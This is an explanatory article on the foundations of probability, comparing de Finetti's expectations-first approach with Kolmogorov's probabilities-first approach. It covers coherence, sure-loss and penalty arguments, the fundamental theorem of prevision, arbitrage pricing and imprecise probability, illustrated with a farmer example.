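# Expectations or probabilities as the starting point for reasoning under uncertainty

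## What does it mean to start from expectations?

In probability theory, an expectation is an estimate of an unknown number, such as the size of a harvest or the sea level in 2100. A probability is a degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that a statement is true. Each can be defined in terms of the other, so a theory of reasoning under uncertainty can start from either. Most modern textbooks start from probabilities, but a smaller school, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, starts from expectations. The statistician Jonathan Rougier (2015), in *APTS Notes on Statistical Inference*, calls this a "long-running debate" and sides firmly with the smaller school.

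The debate concerns an *agent*, meaning any person, organisation or machine that holds beliefs and acts on them. A *random quantity* is any number whose value the agent does not know. Tomorrow's rainfall is one, and so is the thousandth digit of pi for someone who has not worked it out, even though chance plays no part in it. Another set of Rougier's lecture notes, *Expectation and statistical inference*, defines a random quantity as a set of instructions that would yield a number if somebody followed them. The simplest kind is an *indicator*, which equals 1 if a given statement is true and 0 if it is false. A *possible world* is one way things might turn out, specified in every detail that matters to the problem. A *probability distribution* divides the agent's confidence among the possible worlds in shares that are never negative and add up to 1.

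### One example in both directions

Suppose a farmer faces three possible summers. The crop will sell for a different sum in each, and an insurer will pay out if the field floods. All sums are in thousands of pounds.

| World | Probability | Crop | Insurance payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine summer | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Wet summer | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Flood | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

To calculate the expectation of the crop, multiply its value in each world by the probability of that world and add up the results: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 7. The same calculation for the payout gives 0.2 × 5 = 1. No summer brings in exactly £7,000, so an expectation is not the same as the most likely value. Rougier gives a sharper example in *Expectation and statistical inference*. A man will leave £1 million to one of his seven children, depending on the day of the week he dies. Each child's most likely inheritance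 is nothing, so the most likely values add up to zero, even though the children will certainly inherit £1 million between them. Their expectations, a seventh of a million each, add up to the full £1 million.

An expectation can also be read as the agent's *fair price* for a quantity, the price at which the agent would as willingly buy as sell a claim to whatever the quantity turns out to be. Prices that look reasonable separately can still lose the agent money in combination. Suppose the farmer prices the crop at £7,000, the payout at £1,000, and a claim to both at £9,000. A trader can sell the farmer the joint claim, buy the two separate claims for £8,000, and gain £1,000 whatever the weather does. The farmer then suffers a *sure loss*. Prices are *coherent* if no finite set of trades at those prices brings the agent a sure loss.

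Now imagine the same farmer without the column of probabilities. The farmer has never considered how likely a flood is, but knows what each summer would bring and has two firm estimates, 7 for the crop and 1 for the payout. The payout is 5 in a flood and 0 otherwise, so one fifth of it is the indicator of a flood, and its expectation, 0.2, is the probability of a flood. Adding the crop to the payout, subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 gives 1 in a fine summer and 0 otherwise. This is the indicator of a fine summer, so the probability of a fine summer is (7 + 1 − 6)/4 = 0.5. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of a wet summer. The farmer has recovered the whole distribution from two estimates about money, using only the facts that expectations add, that they scale, and that the expectation of a fixed number is that number.

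The example is an instance of a theorem of de Finetti's. Rougier asks only two things of expectations: that none lies below the smallest value its quantity can take, and that E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y), where E stands for "the expectation of". Let X be a quantity with a finite list of possible values x₁, …, xᵣ. An agent's expectations for all functions g of X satisfy those two demands if and only if there are weights w₁, …, wᵣ, none negative and with sum 1, such that

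E[g(X)] = g(x₁)w₁ + … + g(xᵣ)wᵣ.

The weights are the probabilities of the values. This equation is a theorem if we start from expectations and the definition of E if we start from probabilities.

On the *probabilities-first* view, a probability distribution over possible worlds is basic, and the expectation of a quantity is its probability-weighted average over those worlds. On the *expectations-first* view, the agent's expectations are basic and must be coherent, and the probability of a statement is the expectation of its indicator. This is not circular because, as Berkovitz points out in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti did not define an expectation as a weighted sum.

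Much current work in artificial intelligence starts from probabilities. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), for instance, treats modelling a domain as constructing a probability space, which is a set of outcomes with probabilities attached. In *Expectation and statistical inference*, Rougier objects that this approach leaves the things a statistician cares about until last. It first defines uncertain quantities as functions on the space, and only then defines their expectations. Rougier says his own beliefs are about the quantities.

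### Three meanings of "first"

People who argue over whether expectations or probabilities come first may have different questions in mind. One is which notion a theorist defines in terms of the other. Another is which numbers the agent actually stores, whether in a head, a notebook or a computer's memory. A third is whether the standards of rationality apply directly to probabilities or to expectations. Answering one of these questions settles little about the others.

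The quantities a person records can differ from the ones they treat as primitive. In *Lecture Notes on Statistical Inference*, Rougier (2016) reports that his beliefs about a collection of quantities can often obey the axioms for expectations without involving any probabilities. Asked about sea-level rise by 2100, he offers 80 centimetres, adds that less than 40 or more than 350 seems unlikely, and calls these figures guesses. They do not specify a full distribution. But he also observes that statisticians usually start their calculations from a full distribution, whatever they regard as primitive. A statistician who defines probability from expectation may therefore still store probabilities. The farmer could instead keep two estimates in a notebook while regarding them as averages under some distribution that nobody has written down.

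An account can also define probability in terms of expectation but justify its rules in terms of something else. Rougier's two axioms govern expectations, and in the 2016 notes he defines probability as the expectation of an indicator. But he justifies the laws of probability there with an argument about *betting rates*, the prices at which an agent would buy or sell a £1 bet on a statement. He proves that betting rates are safe from exploitation if and only if they obey those laws. He uses this argument partly because a bet is easier to explain to people than the expectation of an indicator.

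The rules of rationality might also apply to something other than expectations or probabilities. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) describe a theory, which they trace to the work of Williams, in which the agent names no prices and only marks certain gambles (uncertain rewards, which may be negative) as acceptable. The rules constrain the set of acceptable gambles, and expectations and probabilities both follow from that set. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the agent's judgements are complete. Zaffalon and Miranda argue that such sets can express more than probabilities can, so they are also a rival to expectations as the starting point.

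### From Huygens to Whittle

Expectation came before the modern definition of probability. In *Libellus de Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, a 1657 treatise on games of chance, the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens took as self-evident that a chance of winning something is worth the sum that would buy the same chance in a fair game. If someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets you choose, Huygens values the choice at 5 shillings. He proves this by constructing a fair game with the same prospects. Two players stake 5 shillings each, and the winner collects the 10 and gives 3 to the loser. The game treats both players alike, and each has an even chance of ending with 3 or 7, so the original choice is worth the 5-shilling stake.

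Huygens extended the method to unequal prospects. A prospect with p equal chances of receiving a and q of receiving b is worth (pa + qb)/(p + q), so three chances of 13 and two of 8 are worth 11. His proofs use the values of games and never use a probability as a number between 0 and 1. But they count equally easy cases, which requires Huygens to judge from the start that those cases are equally likely, so he did not derive probability from value alone.

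Thomas Bayes went further in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), which his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society after Bayes's death. Bayes needed the general laws of chance for his main problem, and he defined probability itself in terms of expectation. For Bayes, the probability of an event is the proper value of an expectation that depends on the event, divided by the value of the thing expected. If a claim to £10 in the event of a flood is worth £2, the probability of a flood is 0.2.

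Bayes then proves that probabilities add by adding expectations. Suppose I will receive a sum N if any one of three events happens, and no two of them can happen together. If my expectations from the three are worth a, b and c, then together they are worth a + b + c. Together they are also an expectation of N if one of the events happens, so the probability of that is (a + b + c)/N, the sum of the three separate probabilities. Price mentions in his covering letter that Bayes had apologised for this "peculiar definition" of probability. He explains that Bayes used it to avoid disputes about the meaning of the word, because everyone would agree that an expectation is worth more when the event is more likely.

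Mayo-Wilson, in *Expectation and Fairness in Huygens' "Value of All Chances"*, reports that historians mostly agree Bayes's definition of probability is not circular, because writers of the period explained expectation through fairness in games. A modern reader may still suspect that the "proper value" of an expectation already depends on probability. The historians tend to regard fairness as a non-mathematical idea, but Mayo-Wilson argues that a rigorous definition of it exists and makes Huygens's proofs valid.

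Textbooks now follow Andrei Kolmogorov in defining probability before expectation. Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of a 1933 German monograph, begins with a set of elementary events, which correspond to possible worlds, and defines an event as a set of these. Each event is assigned a non-negative number, its probability. The set of all elementary events has probability 1, and when two events have no element in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Expectation appears only in the fourth chapter, where it is defined as an integral, the general form of the weighted average in the farmer's example. Kolmogorov modelled this approach on Henri Lebesgue's theory of measure and integration, which first assigns sizes to sets and then integrates functions over them.

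Kolmogorov started from probability to keep both the axioms and the theory built on them simple, but he never claimed that this starting point was compulsory. He noted that other systems express probability through other concepts, to tie the mathematics more closely to experience. Simplicity is a good reason for a mathematician, but it has little bearing on what an agent with limited time and memory should store.

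De Finetti was developing the expectations-first view as a theory of belief in the same period. As a way of teaching ordinary probability theory, the view owes much to a 1970 textbook by the Cambridge mathematician Peter Whittle. The fourth edition, *Probability via Expectation* (Whittle 2000), still takes the expectation operator as primitive where other authors take a probability measure. But Whittle keeps the possible worlds. An earlier edition (Whittle 1992) assumes a *sample space*, the set of all the ways a system might turn out, and then attaches an expectation to each numerical observable on it. So one can define expectations first and still list worlds as Kolmogorov did. *Great expectations* (2025) takes an expectation-based approach to statistics and programming, and leaves open how it compares formally with the measure-based one.

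### When the worlds are too many to list

With three summers, the choice between the views is nearly a matter of taste, but it matters more as the number of worlds grows. An agent that considers k separate yes-or-no statements faces up to 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, and a distribution needs a probability for every possible combination. Thirty statements can give more than a billion. Rougier concedes that, for a rich set of statements, he would find it almost impossible to specify coherent probabilities for everything one could build from them. Even an agent that had the full distribution would have to add up an enormous number of terms to answer a simple question about one part of it.

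Starting from expectations lets the agent specify less. It can state just thirty expectations, one for each indicator, and perhaps a few more for quantities it cares about. Many questions then have no single answer. If the farmer estimates the crop at 7 and has no view about the insurance, the probability of a flood can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Rougier would call the farmer "undecided" about it, and would advise further thought only if that range is too wide for the decision at hand. Probabilities of single statements can also leave other probabilities undetermined. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, give the classical limits. If two statements have probabilities x and y, the probability that both are true lies between the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 and the smaller of x and y. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the range is 0.3 to 0.6.

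Starting from expectations saves effort only if the agent leaves some of them unspecified. An agent with coherent expectations for every function of its quantities has, by de Finetti's theorem, fixed a complete distribution, so it has specified as much as it would have by starting from probabilities. Those who start from probabilities can also leave things unspecified, by working with the set of all distributions that fit what the agent has settled. Or they can assume that many of the statements are independent, so that a small number of probabilities determines the rest. Hosni and Landes note that Bayesian networks, a popular tool in artificial intelligence, get their efficiency from this kind of independence. Rougier is wary of relying on it too freely. He takes its frequent appearance in statistical models as evidence of what statisticians find easy to compute, not of any regularity in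 the world.

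## How did de Finetti derive probability from expectation?

De Finetti used the word *prevision* for an expectation that an agent holds without calculating it from a distribution. He defined it in two ways, one in terms of bets and one in terms of a penalty for error, and derived the laws of probability from each.

In a 1931 paper in Italian, de Finetti began with an imaginary bookmaker who quotes a price for a bet on each of several events and must then accept any bet at those prices, in either direction. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, restates the argument in modern notation and follows its extension from events to general quantities in de Finetti's later treatise, *Theory of Probability*. The agent names a price P(X) for a claim to the quantity X. An opponent then picks a stake c, and the agent gains c(X − P(X)). The agent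 buys the claim if c is positive and sells it if c is negative, so it may have to buy at a price it set too high or sell at one it set too low. The theory is simplest when X lies between two known limits, because an unbounded quantity may have no fair price.

The second definition needs no opponent. Wilkinson (1995), in *Bayes linear covariance matrix adjustment*, takes it as his starting point. The agent announces a number x and later pays a penalty of K(x − X)², where K sets the unit of loss. The prevision P(X) is the number the agent would choose to announce. Take the farmer's insurance payout, which is 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Announcing 0 brings an average penalty of 0.2 × 25 = 5, and announcing 2 also brings 5. Announcing 1, the expectation, brings 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. In general,

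E[(x − X)²] = (x − E(X))² + E(X²) − E(X)²,

and only the first term on the right depends on x, so the best announcement is always E(X).

The argument depends on squaring the distance between x and X. If the penalty were the distance itself, the farmer would do best to announce 0, with an average penalty of 1, compared with 1.6 for announcing 1. An agent facing that penalty does best to announce its median for X, a value that X has at most an even chance of exceeding and at most an even chance of falling below, and medians do not add up the way expectations do.

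### From coherence to the laws of probability

The trades that caused the farmer's sure loss on the joint claim to the crop and the payout work against any agent whose P(X + Y) is greater than P(X) + P(Y) for some X and Y. The payments cancel, and the agent's total gain is P(X) + P(Y) − P(X + Y), which is negative. If P(X + Y) is less than P(X) + P(Y), an opponent can reverse every trade, and the agent loses again. To avoid a sure loss, the agent must therefore have P(X + Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

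The price must also lie within the range of the quantity. If P(X) is above the largest value that X can take, the opponent sells the agent a claim to X, and the agent has overpaid in every world. If P(X) is below the smallest value, the opponent buys the claim. Rougier takes these two rules as axioms, whereas de Finetti derived them from the requirement that the agent avoid a sure loss.

The laws of probability follow from applying the rules to indicators. An indicator is never less than 0, so no probability is negative. If a statement is certain, its indicator is always 1, so its probability is 1. If A and B cannot both be true, their indicators add up to the indicator of "A or B", so their probabilities add up to the probability of "A or B", as in Bayes's proof.

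The two rules are sufficient for coherence as well as necessary. Suppose an agent's previsions obey both rules for every combination of its quantities, and take any finite set of trades at those prices. Each trade brings the agent c(X − P(X)), which has a prevision of zero, so by additivity the agent's total gain also has a prevision of zero. If the agent lost at least some fixed amount in every world, the second rule would make that prevision negative, so the trades cannot guarantee such a loss.

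An agent that gives probability 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A breaks the rules of probability. It will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if A is true, and another 60p for a bet that returns £1 if A is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the agent spends £1.20, gets back £1, and loses 20p whether or not A is true.

The same agent also fails de Finetti's second test of coherence, which requires that no other set of announcements would have brought a lower total penalty in every world. With K = 1, if A is true, the agent's total penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Had it announced 0.5 and 0.5, the total would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case.

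The two tests agree for a geometric reason. The agent's two announcements are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The truth is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the penalty is the squared distance from the announced point to the true one. The coherent announcements are the points on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line. The nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both ends, so an agent that moves there lowers its penalty whether A is true or false.

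With more quantities, the coherent announcements fill a solid region whose corners are possible truths. Let q be a point outside the region, p the nearest point inside it, and v any possible truth. Then

|q − v|² ≥ |p − v|² + |q − p|².

In the example the two sides are equal, since 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02. So for every incoherent set of announcements there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. No other set is closer in every world than a coherent one, because the coherent set's point p is a weighted average of the possible truths, and under those same weights every other set has a higher average penalty. Philosophers call this result *accuracy dominance*.

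The penalty measures an agent's degrees of belief only if they are already coherent. Berkovitz considers an agent with incoherent degrees of belief that uses them as weights to calculate its expected penalty. If its degrees of belief in A and not-A were both 0.6, it would find that 0.5 is the best number to announce for each. Its announcements would then be coherent even though its beliefs were not.

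### The fundamental theorem of prevision

Coherence also restricts previsions that an agent has not yet stated. Suppose its previsions for X₁, …, Xₙ are coherent, and it now considers another quantity Y. By de Finetti's *fundamental theorem of prevision*, the prices for Y that keep the whole set coherent form a closed interval.

Maggis describes the endpoints in two equivalent ways, one using trades and the other using probabilities. In terms of trades, the upper limit for P(Y) is the lowest price of any combination a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ that never pays less than Y. If the agent would pay more than that for Y, an opponent could sell the agent Y, buy the combination for less and keep the difference. Similarly, the lower limit is the highest price of any combination that never pays more than Y. In terms of probabilities, the limits are the smallest and largest expected values of Y among all distributions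 that fit the stated previsions.

When there are finitely many worlds, we can find each endpoint by solving a *linear programme*, a problem that maximises or minimises a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within set limits. Computers solve such problems routinely, although the number of unknowns grows with the number of worlds.

Let X be the number of storms next month, which the agent knows will be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and suppose its only prevision is P(X) = 1. What probability can it give to at least two storms? Write p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the unknown probabilities of the four values. The task is to find the largest and smallest values of p₂ + p₃, given that none of the four is negative and that

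p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 1.

The smallest value is 0, which occurs when exactly one storm is certain. The largest is 0.5, which occurs when no storms and two storms each have probability 0.5. It cannot be larger, because half of X is always at least as great as the indicator of "at least two storms", and half of X has a price of 0.5. If the agent offered 0.55 for a bet on at least two storms, an opponent could sell it the bet, buy half a claim to X for 0.50, and gain at least 0.05 however many storms occurred.

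Suppose the agent settles on 0.3. That choice narrows the range for other quantities. The prevision of X² could previously have been anything from 1 to 3, but now it must lie between 1.6 and 2.8. If the agent needs a figure for X², it can choose one from that range and go on to the next question.

The interval is never empty, so an agent with coherent previsions can always add another without revising the ones it already has. The agent can therefore legitimately leave other questions unanswered. Doing so does not expose it to a sure loss, and it can always answer them later without incurring one. De Finetti objected strongly to theories that demand more. Kolmogorov's probability spaces, for example, come with a field of events that must all have probabilities. Berkovitz quotes de Finetti's rejection of any such ready-made field as "a Procrustean bed", after the brigand of Greek myth who stretched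 or trimmed his guests to fit.

Later theories kept the same structure. *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans, 2012) points out that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, in which an agent may have different buying and selling prices, also pairs a test for irrational assessments with a rule for extending the rational ones. Walley calls this rule *natural extension*.

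### The parallel theorem about asset prices

Financial economists proved nearly the same theorem in the 1970s. An *arbitrage* is a set of trades that makes a profit without risk. By the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a market offers no arbitrage if and only if there is a probability distribution under which every asset's expected payoff, discounted at the risk-free interest rate, lies between the prices at which traders will buy and sell it. Maggis quotes a judgement that this is de Finetti's theorem "with discounting thrown in", and that writers on finance seldom credit him with finding it forty years earlier. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, treats the two as a single theorem, at least for a market with one trading period. The range de Finetti would allow for a new prevision corresponds to the range of arbitrage-free prices for a new contract.

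Coherence is close to the no-arbitrage condition in finance, but the finance condition is usually stricter. Suppose an agent knows that a flood is possible but prices a bet on it at zero, so it is willing to give tickets away. The agent loses money if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, so it has no sure loss and is coherent. A financial theorist would still call the free tickets an arbitrage, because whoever takes them cannot lose and may win. To rule out such cases, every possible world must have a probability above zero. Albanese calls this stricter condition "coherence", so the word's meaning varies between authors.

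With infinitely many worlds, the gap widens. Maggis gives the example of an agent who sets a price of 0 on a quantity that can take any value above 0 and up to 1. An opponent who takes it for nothing gains in every world, but the gain can be arbitrarily small, so the price is still coherent in de Finetti's sense. De Finetti's theorem supplies a distribution that gives this quantity an expectation of 0, but it guarantees only that the probabilities add up over finite collections of mutually exclusive events. No distribution whose probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of such events gives the quantity that expectation.

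### Why de Finetti started from prices

In the preface to *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti declared that probability does not exist. He meant that it is not a property of the world outside our minds, and he compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston or the ether. If he was right, a probability has to be somebody's opinion, and he wanted a practical way to observe that opinion. In lectures in Paris in the 1930s, he called a notion "only a word without meaning" until we know how to verify statements that use it. He followed Einstein, who had given meaning to the simultaneity of distant events by describing a procedure with light signals.

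In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, Suppes traces part of this attitude to the Italian philosopher Giovanni Vailati, whom de Finetti admired. Vailati held that believing one thing rather than another means having different expectations about future experience. In his view, even judging an object's distance is making a forecast from visual signs, and he called such a forecast a *previsione*. Suppes thinks that de Finetti's theory of prevision owes much to Vailati.

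According to Berkovitz, de Finetti held that the axioms of probability should express everything that belongs to the notion of probability and nothing more, and that mathematical elegance and convenience are not enough to justify them. Kolmogorov, by contrast, had chosen his axioms for simplicity. De Finetti thought of probability as a guide to life under uncertainty, so he looked for the axioms in what sensible decisions require.

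These are reasons to start from prices, but they bear less on whether to price quantities or events. In de Finetti's 1931 argument, the bookmaker priced only events, and the argument from sure loss still worked. The case for quantities comes mainly from the fundamental theorem, which lets an agent state whichever estimates it has and leave the rest open.

### Does a price reveal a belief?

One difficulty is that people are not indifferent to risk. Suppose a person with £1,000 values every doubling of wealth equally and thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false. This person would pay at most about £382 for a ticket that pays £1,000 if the statement is true, and would want at least about £618 to issue one. No single price is acceptable for both buying and issuing the ticket, and neither limit is £500, half the payout.

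In 1931, de Finetti conceded that love or fear of risk would affect the terms of a single bet, but replied that his bookmaker had to accept any bet in either direction. For a bookmaker in that position, prices that break the laws of probability bring a sure loss, whatever his attitude to risk. This gives him a good reason to quote coherent prices, but it does not show that those prices equal his degrees of belief.

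Small stakes help more, because for a ticket that pays £1, the same person's buying and selling prices are both within a fiftieth of a penny of 50p. De Finetti argued that we can treat the value of money as proportional to its amount within the limits of everyday affairs, and he preferred to leave the theory of *utility*, the value that a person sets on outcomes, until he needed it. Wilkinson finds this unsatisfactory. He says the stakes should really be in units of utility, but theorists usually define utility in terms of probability, which prevision was supposed to replace.

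Wilkinson prefers to bet in *probability currency*, where the agent trades tickets in a raffle with one fixed prize. Each ticket adds the same amount to the agent's chance of winning, and since it will either win the prize or not, twice as many tickets are worth exactly twice as much. An agent that is indifferent between 60 tickets for certain and 100 tickets if A is true has a prevision of 0.6 for A, however it feels about money. Wilkinson credits a 1961 paper by Smith with developing the idea. Smith imagined a small diamond hidden in a block of beeswax. If nobody knows where in the block the diamond is, a person's chance of getting it equals their share of the wax.

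Probability currency deals with attitudes to risk, but it requires the agent to regard all the raffle tickets as equally likely to win. That is already a judgement of probability, and it plays the same part as the equally easy cases in Huygens's games. Wilkinson strongly suspects that any careful definition of subjective probability or prevision must appeal to equally likely events somewhere. If so, de Finetti's definition does not remove probability from the foundations entirely, because it still needs a few judgements of equal likelihood on which to base all other previsions.

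Small stakes and raffle tickets both fail to measure belief when the value of the winnings depends on the event itself. Suppose the farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.2, but would find an extra pound 1.5 times as useful in a flood as in any other summer. The farmer should then value a £1 flood ticket at (0.2 × 1.5)/(0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 27p. Such prices are coherent, but they mismeasure belief even at the smallest stakes. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same point about Smith's diamond, which would be a poor currency for finding out what somebody thinks about the diamond market. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* treats this as the main obstacle to identifying beliefs from preferences, and argues that any complete solution needs information about preferences that go beyond choices, so betting alone would not be enough.

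Betting may also disturb the beliefs it is meant to measure. De Finetti worried that an agent and a bookmaker might exploit differences in information or shrewdness, which would give the agent a motive to hide its real opinion. This was one of his reasons for preferring the penalty in his later work. But the penalty does not remove every disturbance. Berkovitz notes that being asked to bet may prompt an agent to form an opinion about an event it had never thought about. Being asked to announce an opinion under a penalty would surely do the same.

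### Measurement, instruments and accuracy

Berkovitz argues that de Finetti used bets to measure degrees of belief. Critics often read de Finetti instead as defining a degree of belief as a disposition to bet, which would make his theory about behaviour and leave belief out. On Berkovitz's reading, a bet is like a voltmeter, which measures a voltage the battery already had and can give a wrong reading. De Finetti's worries about risk and shrewd bookmakers make sense only if bets can also give wrong readings. He also never said that he was changing the definition of probability when he moved from bets to the penalty, as he would have been if the procedure were the definition. Berkovitz admits that de Finetti sometimes wrote as if the procedure defined prevision, but Berkovitz's reading makes better sense of the later work.

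This reading greatly weakens the examples about risk and floods, because a measurement can fail in some cases without discrediting what it measures. It does not explain why beliefs should be coherent. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that arguments from sure loss depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. A person might have good practical reasons to avoid losing money but no reason to think that incoherent beliefs are defective as beliefs.

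Berkovitz replies with an instrumentalist interpretation, on which expectations are tools for managing uncertainty and are judged by how well they do that. If knowledge itself is a matter of usefulness, then showing that incoherent expectations are less useful gives an epistemic reason to avoid them, and calling that reason merely practical assumes that instrumentalism is false. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who accept the instrumentalist view of knowledge or are open to it.

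Some critics even doubt that incoherence leaves an agent worse off. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that an incoherent agent can also make a sure gain. The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 would sell both bets for a total of £1.20, pay out £1 and keep 20p. Berkovitz answers that a coherent agent could accept the same favourable bets without being open to the corresponding loss. Another objection is that the value of several bets together need not be the sum of their separate values. To someone who needs a $2 bus ticket, one $1 prize may be useless but two very welcome. Adding up penalties also assumes that values can be summed. Berkovitz concedes this, and suggests that de Finetti used simple cases to show an advantage of coherence that exists more widely. He infers this partly from de Finetti's lack of interest in generalising the arguments, which is better evidence that de Finetti believed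 in this wider advantage than that it exists.

Berkovitz also concludes from the instrumentalist reading that, for de Finetti, only verifiable events have probabilities. Nobody can settle a bet on something nobody can ever check, so an agent can set absurd prices for such bets and never lose money on them. In quantum mechanics, no experiment can verify a particle's exact position and exact momentum together, so each could have a probability even though the combination had none.

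The philosopher James M. Joyce tries to justify coherence without appealing to money or usefulness. He treats a degree of belief in a statement as an estimate of the statement's indicator, and judges the estimate by how close it is to the indicator's actual value. Accuracy dominance then becomes a purely intellectual criticism of incoherent beliefs, because some coherent alternative is closer to the truth in every world. Berkovitz objects that two ideas of a good estimate conflict here. Suppose all the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 that a biased coin will land heads, and it lands heads. A belief of 0.9 would score better than 0.3 on Joyce's measure of accuracy, even though 0.3 was the best belief to have.

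That complaint is fair against using a single outcome to grade a single belief. It has less force against the dominance argument, where the agent does not have to know the outcome, because announcing 0.5 and 0.5 is closer to the truth than announcing 0.6 and 0.6 whichever way things turn out. The choice of the squared penalty is a more serious weakness. If we measure error by absolute difference, both pairs have a total error of 1 either way, and the incoherent agent is no worse off. Joyce therefore has to argue for conditions that a measure of accuracy should satisfy, and he later acknowledged that he had not justified all of his original ones.

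Wilkinson avoids these disputes by relying less on the definition. He introduces the prevision of a quantity through the penalty, then assumes that prevision is additive and lies between the quantity's smallest and largest possible values. He treats it as a one-number summary of the quantity that is interesting whether or not there is a decision to make.

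## When do expectations say more than probabilities?

An agent with a definite expectation for every quantity gains nothing by recording expectations instead of probabilities, as long as the quantities are bounded. Its expectations include a probability for every statement, because a statement's indicator is a bounded quantity whose expectation is the statement's probability. Its probabilities also determine all its expectations. For quantities with finitely many values, this is de Finetti's theorem about weights.

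Quantities with infinitely many values need one more step. The fraction F of the farmer's field that will flood can be any number from 0 to 1. Rounding F down to the nearest hundredth gives a quantity with only 101 possible values, so its expectation follows from 101 probabilities. F exceeds this rounded quantity by less than 0.01, so the probabilities fix E(F) to within 0.01. Rounding to thousandths fixes it to within 0.001, and only one value of E(F) is consistent with every level of rounding. The argument uses only finite sums, so the probabilities need only be *finitely additive*, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

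The equivalence fails when the agent's beliefs leave several distributions open, and it fails again when quantities have no upper limit.

### Two sets of beliefs with the same probabilities

Suppose the farmer consults two forecasters. The first gives a probability of 0.5 to a fine summer, 0.3 to a wet summer and 0.2 to a flood, as in the farmer's original table. The second gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The farmer respects both and has no view about how much weight each deserves, so every weighted average of the two forecasts remains a candidate. These averages form a *credal set*, M1, which is a set of distributions that together represent one state of belief. If we plot distributions as points, M1 is the line segment that joins the two forecasts.

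In M1, the probability of a fine summer ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, that of a wet summer from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of a flood from 0.2 to 0.3. The ranges for compound events such as "no flood" follow by subtraction from 1. Let M2 be the set of all distributions that respect these ranges. It contains all of M1 and many other distributions, such as 0.4 for fine, 0.3 for wet and 0.3 for flood. Someone who asked a farmer only for the lowest and highest probability of each event could not tell whether the farmer held M1 or M2.

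The expected value of a contract can distinguish M1 from M2. Suppose a contract pays £1,000 in a wet summer, costs £1,000 in a flood, and does nothing in a fine summer. In thousands of pounds, its expected value is the probability of a wet summer minus the probability of a flood. This is 0.1 under the first forecast, 0.2 under the second, and in between under their averages. The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the credal set, so the contract's lower expectation under M1 is 0.1. Under M2 it is 0, because M2 includes the distribution that gives a wet summer and a flood 0.3 each. A cautious farmer with M1 would pay up to £100 for the contract, and one with M2 would pay nothing. In every distribution in M1, a wet summer is more probable than a flood by at least 0.1, and separate bounds on each event cannot express this relation.

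Translating an estimate into probabilities can lose information in the same way. If the farmer estimates the crop at 7 and has no other opinion, the probability of a flood is at most 1/3, that of a fine summer is between 1/4 and 2/3, and that of a wet summer is at most 3/4. From those ranges alone, the farmer could conclude only that the expected crop is between about 5.3 and 8.7.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pucella (2002), in *Reasoning About Expectation*, stated this difference as a theorem about two formal languages. Sentences in the first compare weighted sums of likelihoods, for example "the likelihood of p plus twice the likelihood of q is at least 0.8". Sentences in the second compare expectations of quantities built from statements, such as p + q, the number of true statements among p and q. For a single probability distribution, the languages are equally expressive. The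 expectation of p + q is the likelihood of p plus the likelihood of q, and a translation along these lines produces a sentence whose length is at most proportional to that of the original.

When uncertainty is represented by a set of probability distributions, a language for lower expectations is strictly more expressive than one for lower probabilities. For example, no sentence about lower probabilities is equivalent to "the lower expectation of p + q is greater than 1/2", because two sets of distributions can satisfy exactly the same sentences about lower probabilities when only one of them satisfies this one. Deciding whether a sentence can be true is still NP-complete in both languages, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. Halpern and Pucella also find the rules for reasoning about lower expectations much more elegant than those for lower probabilities.

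Imprecision alone does not create the gap. The lower probabilities in the farmer's example form a *belief function*, a kind of lower probability that satisfies extra inequalities about overlapping events. For the largest credal set compatible with a belief function, a simple formula gives the lower expectations from the lower probabilities. The lower expectation is the quantity's smallest value plus the sum of each step up to the next value times the lower probability of reaching at least that next value. For the contract, this gives −1 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 0, where 0.7 is the lower probability of no flood and 0.3 that of a wet summer. This is correct for M2, the largest such set, but not for M1.

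### Separate prices for buying and selling

Walley's theory of imprecise probability starts from lower expectations. Zaffalon and Miranda trace the theory to Smith, who devised the diamond-in-beeswax example and suggested that de Finetti's approach could accommodate indeterminate probabilities. Williams made the suggestion precise, but his work went largely unnoticed until Walley built on it.

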